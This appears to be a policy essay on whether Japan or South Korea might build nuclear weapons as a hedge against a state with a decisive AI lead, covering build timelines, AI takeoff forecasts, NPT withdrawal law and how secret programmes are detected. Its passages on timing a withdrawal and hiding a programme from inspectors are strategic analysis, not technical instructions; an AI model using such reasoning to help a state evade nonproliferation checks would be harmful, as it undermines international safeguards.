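Fuhrmann collected estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb, which range from less than six months to two years. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission whom Hymans quotes, thought that any well-industrialised society could build a bomb in less than three years. They expected Japan and South Korea to be faster because of their nuclear power industries. A former head of Israeli military intelligence estimated that almost any industrialised country would need four to five years.

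Konstantin Asmolov, a Korea specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, said in August 2026 that South Korea would need one and a half to two years to build a bomb. *Востоковед Асмолов* (2026), which reports his estimate for the Russian state media outlet RT, gives no reasoning for it. South Korea would probably need longer than Japan, because it has no commercial plant for making fissile material.

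All these estimates assume that the government has already decided to build a bomb and that nobody interferes. They also assume that the work goes well, which is why the forecasts for Iran were so wrong. A country that left the NPT lawfully would have to give notice first. AI might speed up the work or help others discover it. A reasonable range for Japan to build a first device is one to three years, and South Korea would probably be near the upper end.

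### From a first device to a surviving force

A first device may have little military use. South Africa's first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had one or two weapons by the 1990s, but Hymans took its failed test in 2006 as a sign that it had none that worked.

The stages of building a nuclear force can be years apart. France tested a device six years after deciding to build a bomb, put bombers into service after ten years and began keeping a submarine at sea at all times after 20.

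A latent state today could skip some of this work. South Korea already makes ballistic missiles and has fired one from a conventionally powered submarine, so it might have a few deliverable weapons fairly soon after its first device. Those missiles could reach North Korea and parts of China but not the United States, so South Korea would also need a new class of missile if the United States were the AI leader.

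### Short, medium and long takeoffs

Forecasters disagree widely about the length of the takeoff window, and most estimate only the first part of it, namely how soon AI could take over AI research and how quickly superintelligence would follow. They say much less about how long a country would then need to turn superintelligence into military and economic power.

The shortest estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that an AI company would probably be able to replace all its human researchers in 2027. It put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. It also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if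 better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

The same group's earlier work gives a medium estimate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the figure was closer to 75 percent. IAPS similarly expects a takeoff of months to years, and thinks this would probably give rivals time to notice and respond. A much faster takeoff might surprise them, and a much slower one might never give the leader a decisive advantage.

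Those who expect a longer takeoff seldom give a date. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he considers an explosion of progress after that far from inevitable. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research however clever the AI became. Pimpale forecasts much cheaper military hardware in the mid-2030s, which would give other states about a decade.

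### What a hundredfold increase would mean

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

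If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 6.7 times during a two-year bomb programme, growing roughly a hundredfold (2^6.7 ≈ 100). They would rise from 27 hours, a little over three working days, to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

The hundredfold figure compares the leader's AI with its own earlier AI, so it does not mean that the leader would be a hundred times stronger than its rivals. Power depends on the gap between countries. If a rival stayed six months behind throughout, the leader's time horizons would always be only about three times as long as the rival's.

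Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time still looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two.

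The tasks also differ from most of the work involved in defeating an enemy. A computer can check the answers to most of them, but a blockade plan or a prediction of how a frightened government will react is hard to check. AI does less well where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, another research group, warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

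Even inside AI companies, AI's progress on real work looks slower than its progress on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon on real work grew at METR's rate, it would reach the same level about a year and a half later. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the delay may be longer.

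### How fast each side can move

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy made a more useful comparison between how fast the leader turns AI progress into a usable advantage and how fast the states it threatens can adapt.

States have adapted too slowly before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. Even so, the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

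Winter-Levy and Lalwani had existing nuclear powers in mind, which can often adapt cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers or driving the real ones faster. A state without nuclear weapons has to build an arsenal before it can protect one, so it can adapt only as fast as it can build a bomb.

The AI-leading power would also face delays. Its armed forces would have to test new systems, write new doctrine and retrain people, and they would be especially careful if a mistake could start a nuclear war. Winter-Levy expects these political and institutional delays to outlast the technical ones, though he thinks nobody can know by how much.

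Building missile defences would also take time. One American plan he mentions would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI might greatly shorten that schedule, but builders would still have to pour concrete and launch satellites, and other countries would see this.

Some advantages would arrive much faster and less visibly, such as better analysis of intelligence the leader had already collected. Cyberattacks also need little new hardware.

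These delays protect a would-be nuclear state less than an existing one. The leader needs a nearly perfect first strike or missile shield only against a country that can already retaliate. Against an unfinished programme, it could use the sanctions, sabotage and bombers it has now.

### When the hedge would have to begin

The latest safe starting date is the date the lead becomes overwhelming minus the length of the programme. Suppose a first device takes two years, a few deliverable weapons take five, and a force that could survive an attack takes ten. The five-year and ten-year figures are rough guesses, and France needed twice the ten years assumed here before it could keep a submarine constantly at sea.

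| Lead becomes overwhelming | Latest start for a first device | Latest start for a few deliverable weapons | Latest start for a survivable force |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | End of 2026 | End of 2023 | End of 2018 |
| End of 2031 | End of 2029 | End of 2026 | End of 2021 |
| End of 2036 | End of 2034 | End of 2031 | End of 2026 |

The first row assumes superintelligence at the end of 2027 and one more year to make use of it. A government that started in December 2026 could only just finish a single device by then. The second row assumes superintelligence in mid-2029 and two and a half years to make use of it, by which time the government could have a few deliverable weapons. It would have time for a survivable force only by the date in the third row, which is close to Pimpale's date for cheaper weapons.

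These dates leave out the time a government spends deciding. Bhutto was already talking about a Pakistani bomb in 1965, seven years before the programme began, and a Japanese cabinet would have to overturn a policy from 1967. If a government debated for two years, every date in the table would move two years earlier.

A cautious government would still want proof of the danger before taking such a risk, but much of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, and Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. But METR thought much of the hidden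 evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a government that stole it might still be unsure of the danger.

Forecasts can also change faster than a government can act. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. A ministry that had planned around the first date would have lost more than a year of warning. In November the same group found that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was very unlikely under its model from less than three months earlier.

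Experts can also become alarmed too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks. A government that started a bomb programme in March because experts were alarmed could not easily have cancelled it in November.

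Leaders who want to wait for better evidence can prepare so that a later programme would take less time. A country that cut the time it needed for a first device from two years to six months could put off its decision by a year and a half. A South Korean enrichment plant would shorten a later programme somewhat, whatever Seoul's reason for building it. But the plant would take years to build, and it would do little to speed up the submarines, hidden launchers and communications that a survivable force needs.

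## Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT lets its non-nuclear members develop the ability to make nuclear weapons but not make them. A member that wanted nuclear weapons as a hedge against an AI-leading power would have to leave the treaty or break it. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and other governments still disagree about whether that withdrawal was valid.

### What Article X requires

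The first paragraph of Article X sets out how a state can leave the NPT. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces most of that paragraph to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The paragraph begins by recognising that each member may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". Soviet negotiators had thought an exit clause unnecessary, because a state could always leave a treaty. The Americans insisted on one, saying that the Senate would not ratify the treaty otherwise. The two sides compromised on a sovereign right to withdraw, subject to conditions.

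The main condition for leaving is that the state decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Neither superpower wanted to define these events in advance. They had used the vague wording in 1963 to allude to China's coming bomb without naming China. The wording also reassured West Germany and Italy, which feared that NATO might dissolve and did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever. American officials emphasised violations by other members as a reason to leave, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war.

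A state leaving the treaty must give three months' notice to all other members and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events behind its decision. The test ban treaty had the same notice period but did not require states to inform the Council or give reasons. Brazil objected that a withdrawal was not automatically the Council's business, and Romania wanted to remove the requirement to give reasons, but neither succeeded. A departing state therefore has to make a public case, and other governments have three months to respond before its obligations end.

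### North Korea's two announcements

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand to inspect two sites that North Korea called military. In May the Security Council asked it to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. North Korea then claimed a special status under the treaty for almost ten years, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for most of that time.

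The agreement collapsed after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal and would leave the treaty the next day. It reasoned that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

The argument that North Korea had only suspended its 1993 notice is weak. Article X does not mention suspending a notice. General treaty law lets a state revoke one before it takes effect, and other governments could reasonably treat the 1993 notice as revoked. North Korea would then have owed them a new statement of reasons and another three months' notice, which would have run until 10 April 2003. The Security Council discussed the matter on 9 April but only expressed concern. Once April had passed, the lack of full notice mattered much less.

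Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, blames China for keeping the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the treaty. This wording leaves unclear whether the withdrawal counted, since "retract" suggests that it might not have, yet North Korea could "return" only if it had left.

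The treaty's members have also avoided deciding whether North Korea lawfully left. Ford describes how the organisers of NPT meetings kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk. Displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a member, and throwing it away would have implied that it had left lawfully.

The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* warned before the 2005 review conference that the Security Council's inaction over North Korea's withdrawal sent "a dangerous message" to other states thinking of leaving. North Korea faced no Council sanctions in the more than three years between announcing its withdrawal and its first nuclear test. But it had China's protection, which Japan or Germany could hardly count on.

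### Three legal disputes

Governments and lawyers disagree about who judges a state's reasons for leaving. During the negotiations, Egypt argued that withdrawal should depend on an actual violation, or on another state supplying nuclear weapons, rather than on the departing state's discretion. The final text leaves the decision to the departing state. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and judge the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal.

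Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the right to withdraw "qualified", and *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* emphasises the UN Security Council's authority to act against withdrawals that could threaten international peace. These positions are closer than they sound, because the Council's power to impose sanctions comes from the UN Charter, and it can therefore sanction even a state that followed the NPT's withdrawal rules.

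Another dispute is whether a state can leave after breaking the treaty. Some argue that a state should not be able to escape its obligations by violating them first. The more common view is that it can leave but remains responsible for what it did as a member. This follows from the general law of treaties, under which leaving a treaty does not cancel liabilities that arose while the state was bound by it. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve non-nuclear states, holds that this law applies to withdrawal alongside Article X. Japan and Germany belong to the group, so if either left the treaty, other governments could cite its own position against it.

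The most practical dispute is over material and equipment that a state acquired for peaceful use while it was a member. The standard IAEA inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the NPT, so a state could build an enrichment plant with foreign help, leave, and claim that the plant was no longer subject to inspection.

Supplier countries try to prevent this through their own contracts. American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear states to give the United States the right to demand its material and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. That right would be difficult to enforce, because nobody can easily remove a reactor that has run for thirty years, and a government that had decided to build a bomb might refuse to hand over its plutonium. Stopping new supplies is easier. South Korea gets nearly a third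 of its electricity from nuclear power and has no enrichment plant, so a fuel embargo would eventually hurt it badly.

### Attempts to make leaving more costly

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, proposed that the Security Council decide on penalties before the next case arose. If a state left the NPT after the IAEA had found it in breach, the Council would automatically treat this as a threat to international peace. The state would have to give up, under IAEA supervision, the sensitive material and equipment it had obtained as a member. Agreeing on this in advance would make it harder for a permanent member to protect a friendly state once it had given notice of withdrawal.

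In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the UN Security Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. But it set no automatic penalty, and any permanent member could still veto a proposed one.

Reform through the NPT's own conferences has been no easier, because they work by consensus. Many non-nuclear members also dislike accepting new restrictions while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 could not agree on a final document, so it adopted no new rules on withdrawal. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".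 The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

The negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. Japan and South Korea were among the countries unhappy about this. Members that could not agree even to mention the only state to have announced its withdrawal seem unlikely to agree on penalties for the next state to do so. The next review conference is not until 2031, which could be after a short or medium takeoff window ends.

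### Iran's threats to leave

Iran was still in the treaty in late November 2026, though it had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after American and Israeli attacks in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Iran replied that it had denied inspectors access because of the attacks.

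Ten days later, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the country had not decided whether to leave and that this would depend on American behaviour. He said Iran still followed a religious decree against nuclear weapons by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but added, "we do not know what will happen in the future". Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that he also listed conditions for ending the war with the United States, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade. For now, Iran seems to be using the threat to leave mainly to gain leverage in negotiations.

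Some members of Iran's parliament want to leave the treaty. Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent proposal to do so in September, arguing that membership now brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the parliament's national security committee, replied that senior officials had ruled this out. According to the Egyptian news site Veto, he personally thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could harm the country.

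By November the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being, but the argument in Iran continued (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 15 November the foreign ministry said Iran would honour the treaty for as long as it was a member, Sputnik reported. Eight days later the chairman of the national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

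### Could an AI lead be an extraordinary event?

No state has tried to leave the NPT because of another country's AI, so whether an AI lead would be valid grounds for withdrawal has to be judged from the treaty's wording and history. The best argument that it would be is that the withdrawing state itself decides what counts as valid grounds. Rusk's examples, the end of NATO and the outbreak of war, also support this view. Neither is in itself a nuclear event, but either could leave a country without the protection that had allowed it to go without a bomb. An AI lead that made an ally's nuclear guarantee worthless would have the same effect.

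The United States set a useful precedent in December 2001, when it gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose withdrawal clause was almost identical to the NPT's. It argued that other states and terrorists were acquiring, or trying to acquire, weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of a violation. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. A state worried about AI could similarly argue that new technology had changed the danger it faced.

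However, the events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. A rival's faster economic growth or better software does not obviously qualify. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists AI among the destabilising technologies that members face, but it is a press summary with no legal force.

The tense of the clause is also a problem, because the events must already "have jeopardized" the state's interests, whereas a hedge responds to something that may happen later. Brazil proposed covering circumstances that "may arise". Nigeria proposed allowing withdrawal when another state's refusal to join threatened the "existing or potential balance of power" in a region, and later suggested adding developments "likely to jeopardize" national interests. None of this broader wording is in the treaty, which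 suggests that a feared shift in power is not enough to justify withdrawal. This inference is not certain, since Canada opposed Nigeria's first proposal partly out of concern that it might delay ratification.

A careful government would therefore say as little as possible about AI in general. If China led, Japan could argue that Chinese AI had exposed American nuclear forces to attack and so removed the protection on which Japan's membership depended. This argument is fairly close to Rusk's NATO example. If the United States led, Japan would have a harder case, because American control over access to AI models, however damaging, has little to do with nuclear weapons. An explicit military threat from a nuclear-armed AI leader would fit the withdrawal clause much better, but by then it would probably be too late to begin a nuclear weapons programme.

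The legal merits of Japan's withdrawal might matter less than the vetoes that the United States and China hold as permanent members of the Security Council. If Japan left because it feared a Chinese lead in AI, China could propose sanctions and the United States could block them. If it feared an American lead instead, Japan would need China or Russia to block American proposals. Both might welcome a split between Japan and the United States, but neither wants a Japanese bomb. If the United States led in AI, it could also cut off Japan's access to American models without the Council's approval.

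### Leaving openly or building in secret

A state that gives notice before it starts work on a weapon breaks no promise, and its allies can defend it on legal grounds. But the notice also warns every rival that it may be about to build one. If a first device takes one to three years, the three-month notice period is only the start of the time when the state is vulnerable. Inspectors would normally lose access when the notice expired, and the AI-leading power might then assume the worst about everything they could no longer see.

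A state that builds a weapon while still in the treaty might hide its plans and keep its foreign fuel supplies and trade. Ardestani follows this logic in suggesting that Iran should leave only after it has a weapon. But building one as a member would be a clear breach, and discovery would give the AI-leading power a reason to act and a much better chance of winning support for sanctions. The state would also have to hide the work from inspectors it was still obliged to admit.

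Japan's more attractive course is to do the lawful preparation while still in the treaty and give notice only when little work remains. Notice would then add at most three months to the programme. Other governments could complain that Japan had abused its access to civilian technology, but they would struggle to prove a violation if the material had stayed under inspection until Japan left. South Korea could not do this soon because it would first need a plant to make fissile material.

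Giving notice could also start a negotiation. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 as part of a joint statement in which the United States offered assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons. An AI-leading power might make a similar offer to an ally that had given notice, perhaps with guaranteed access to its models. The ally could suspend its withdrawal in return, but if the leading power later broke its promises, other governments would probably insist that the ally give three months' notice again.

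## Could an AI leader detect a secret programme?

A state that built a bomb in secret would have to fool foreign intelligence agencies as well as inspectors. Iraq, Iran and Syria each hid a large nuclear project for years, but each project was discovered before it produced a weapon. An AI leader would probably find such projects sooner, unless AI helped the builders hide them more than it helped the leader find them.

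### What gives a programme away

Inspectors visit sites and take swipe samples, which can reveal tiny particles of nuclear material. Satellites photograph construction, and intelligence agencies intercept communications. Orders for specialised equipment can be traced through suppliers and shippers. People who work on a programme sometimes defect or pass on secrets. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks the most powerful insights into Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence rather than inspections, according to MIT News' *Explained*.

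All these methods work best against the production of fissile material, which takes many people and a lot of time. Reactors, which produce plutonium, give off heat visible to infrared satellites and leak small amounts of radioactive gas. Enrichment plants are harder to find because they rarely leak the chemical that would identify them. Assembling the final weapon takes so little space that Kemp calls it "nearly impossible to detect".

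Sensors spread across a country could in theory pick up traces of secret production. But Kemp found in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* that nobody had deployed a robust system of such sensors. Detectors were expensive and not sensitive enough, and simple countermeasures could defeat them.

A South Korean programme would probably be easier to detect than a Japanese one, because South Korea would first need a plant to produce fissile material. Japan could use its existing plutonium, but inspectors might notice if any went missing.

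### Iraq: a failure, then a false alarm

Iraq's programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, according to Davis and Kay in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Both men took part in the inspections that exposed it after the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre throughout the 1980s, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared. Much of the secret work went on in other buildings at the same centre. The agency also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

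Those services missed the programme too. Iraq had chosen an old enrichment method that most experts thought too inefficient to use. During the war, analysts guessed that the largest enrichment site was a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They realised its importance only after an American plane, diverted from another mission, happened to hit it and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment.

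In May 1991 an Iraqi defector said he had worked as an engineer on a huge enrichment project. Inspectors then followed intelligence tips to a military compound and arrived without warning on 28 June. Guards refused to let them in, but the inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. They chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. In September another team found the records of the weapon design work at a site in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days.

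The IAEA's broader powers date from the Additional Protocol of 1997. Baute (2004) argues in *Timeline Iraq* that inspectors with such powers could have prevented most of the secret work at the research centre. He led the IAEA's Iraq office, so he had reason to think well of inspections, but later events support his argument.

Intelligence agencies overlooked Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s. After inspectors left the country in December 1998, they did not return for almost four years. Foreign governments still had satellite pictures, defectors' stories and records of attempted purchases, and many of them assumed that Iraq had revived the programme. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of this. The United States invaded that month anyway, and searches afterwards found no revived programme either.

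In March 2026 the American director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment since the attacks of June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Inspectors are shut out of important sites, so outsiders have little means of checking that claim.

### Iran and Syria: early suspicion and late proof

On 14 August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group held a press conference in Washington about two secret sites, at Natanz and Arak (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*). Many accounts credit the group with discovering the sites, but Lewis (2007) disagrees in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*. He cites reporting from 2002 that American agencies had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing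 records, and had given the IAEA its coordinates weeks before the press conference. The group was also wrong about the plant's purpose.

According to a Reuters archive entry, the IAEA instead did not know of the sites in August. Lewis's version is more convincing because the head of the IAEA confirmed the earlier date that December. In an earlier Arms Control Wonk post, *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Lewis says the United States probably also had a source inside the smuggling network that supplied Iran. If he is right, ordinary intelligence found Natanz while Iran was still building it.

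American intelligence took much longer to understand what Syria was doing, as officials explained in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They gave roughly this sequence:

1. North Korean nuclear specialists began working with senior Syrian officials around 1997. American analysts recognised this only in 2001, when new information made sense of older reports.
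2. By 2003 they thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, but did not know where it was taking place.
3. In 2005 they learned that there was a project in eastern Syria. Satellite searches then found a large building near the Euphrates. Syria had already finished the outside, and nothing visible showed that it contained a reactor.
4. In the spring of 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken at the site, some from inside the building. The pictures showed a reactor of a North Korean type.

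The reactor was within weeks or months of starting when Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor. They also believed its plutonium was meant for weapons, but with only low confidence, because they had not found the rest of a weapons programme.

These cases exclude undiscovered programmes, so they may make detection look easier than it is. North Korea, for example, kept a large enrichment plant hidden until 2010, when it chose to show the plant to a visiting Stanford professor, according to an article on the website of Decision Sciences, which sells detection equipment.

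### A model of hiding and searching

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how AI might change the odds. It scores the ability of states to evade detection, P, and the ability of the rest of the world to detect them, D. In 2025 P starts at 20 and D at 50. These are index points with no natural unit, and only the gap between them matters:

gap = P − D

The gap starts at −30, which favours the searchers. It determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

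chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The paper also prints a version of the formula with the opposite sign, under which better evasion would make detection more likely. The version above matches what the authors say they mean. The 0.10 is the minimum chance of detection, since they think there is always some chance of discovery, however well a programme is hidden.

| Gap (P − D) | Chance of detection |
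|---|---|
| −30 | Nearly 100% |
| −10 | 98% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +10 | 12% |
| +30 | 10% |

Almost all of the change happens within about ten points of zero, so a state could go from near-certain discovery to probable success in a few years.

The model also needs a hazard, the rate at which states try to build a bomb in secret. It uses 5 percent a year for the whole world, which is equivalent to ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5 percent chance of trying in a given year. As a check, the secret programmes discovered since 1991, excluding two that began earlier, give a rate of about 6 percent a year. But this count misses any attempt that nobody discovered.

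In a second version, states respond to opportunity. The hazard hardly changes until evasion is well ahead of detection, doubles at a gap of about 45 points and can rise to four times its original level. The expected number of undetected attempts is the hazard multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years.

Evasion improves smoothly. At first it doubles about every 36 months if AI advances slowly, every 25 months at a moderate pace and every 7 months at the fastest. It levels off at 120 because AI cannot remove every physical limit. Detection improves in two modest steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven, because Allison and Herzog expect international bodies to upgrade their methods mainly after crises.

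| Scenario | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI growth | 0.17 | 16% |
| Moderate AI growth | 0.26 | 23% |
| Very fast AI growth | 0.40 | 33% |
| Very fast, and states respond to opportunity | 1.44 | 76% |
| The same, with heavy investment in detection | 0.90 | 59% |

The 0.40 is easy to reproduce. With very fast AI growth, evasion overtakes detection after about a year, and the chance of detection stays close to its 10 percent minimum for the remaining nine years. An attempt rate of 5 percent a year over those nine years gives 0.45 expected attempts, and 90 percent of those, or about 0.40, escape detection. The paper treats attempts as independent random events, so the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33 percent.

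Heavy investment means three large improvements in detection, after one, three and six years. It cuts the expected number from 0.17 to 0.003 with slow AI growth, and halves it with moderate growth. With very fast growth, the number falls only from 0.40 to 0.39 if states don't respond to opportunity. If they do, it falls from 1.44 to 0.90, mainly because fewer states start programmes when the gap is smaller rather than because more programmes are found.

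### What the model leaves out

Allison and Herzog chose the model's numbers because they seemed plausible, and nobody has measured P or D. They present the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. In the model, detection is almost certain at the starting gap. That looks optimistic given what happened in Iraq and Syria, although detection methods have improved since then.

The hazard also leaves out political effects such as fear of an AI leader, which would presumably make more states want a bomb. The results are proportional to the hazard, so if that fear doubled it, the 0.40 would become 0.80. AI growth even faster than the fastest case would matter much less, because the total cannot exceed 0.45 while the hazard stays at 5 percent.

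In the model, each attempt has a single chance of being detected, which depends on the gap at the time. A real programme lasts for years, and other states could find it in any of them. If the model's minimum detection chance of 10 percent applied separately each year, they would find a three-year programme 27 percent of the time. An undetected attempt may also fail to produce a bomb, since many past programmes failed without anyone stopping them.

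The most important assumption for a world with an AI leader is that AI help is widely available. In the model, would-be nuclear states use ordinary commercial AI, while slow international organisations do much of the searching. That could describe a world in which many countries have similar AI, but not one that a single country dominates.

### If one state has the best AI and the best spies

An AI leader could limit the help that others get from its models. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted access to a powerful model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Several companies have also added safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. A government that rented its AI from the leader's companies could reveal a secret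 programme by asking for help with it. It could use its own models instead, but they would probably be weaker.

The leader's intelligence services could use better tools without waiting for an international agreement. Sheffield reports in *Opportunities and Challenges for AI-Enhanced Decision Making in Nuclear Proliferation Detection* that the American agency responsible for nuclear security has already worked on using AI to spot early signs of a weapons programme.

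In the model's terms, evasion would improve slowly and detection quickly, so the gap would stay below zero. If it never rose above −10, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years would be under 0.01. States that expected discovery would also be less likely to try. Faster AI progress would then make secret programmes harder to hide, the opposite of the paper's result. But if other countries' models were only a few months behind and could help just as much with concealment, the paper's more worrying figures would be better estimates.

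Past cases suggest where AI would help. American agencies had reports about Syria from the late 1990s that they did not understand until 2001, and a system that reread old intelligence whenever new intelligence arrived might have saved years. In Iraq, inspectors seized about 70,000 pages that experts had to translate and analyse, which AI could now do very quickly. A model that can break into computer systems might also obtain such records remotely.

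AI would help less where evidence was missing or analysts' assumptions were wrong. Photographs from the ground settled what was inside the Syrian building, which no analysis of satellite pictures could have shown. An AI trained on what experts had written before 1991 might have dismissed Iraq's enrichment method, as the experts did.

AI could also produce many false alarms. Suppose software watches 10,000 industrial sites, one of which is a secret enrichment plant. If it has a 95 percent chance of flagging the plant and a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the other sites, it will probably flag the plant along with about 100 innocent sites. Someone would still have to check each flagged site with an informant, an intercepted message or a visit. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) warns that opponents can also attack the AI that analyses satellite images.

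Open societies would probably be easier to watch than Iraq or Syria. Kemp notes that human intelligence is especially unreliable in closed countries such as North Korea. Japan and South Korea have a free press, and their armed forces and nuclear industries work closely with American ones. If the United States were the AI leader, it would start with many contacts in both countries. In the 1980s, an informant showed the United States what was happening inside Taiwan's programme.

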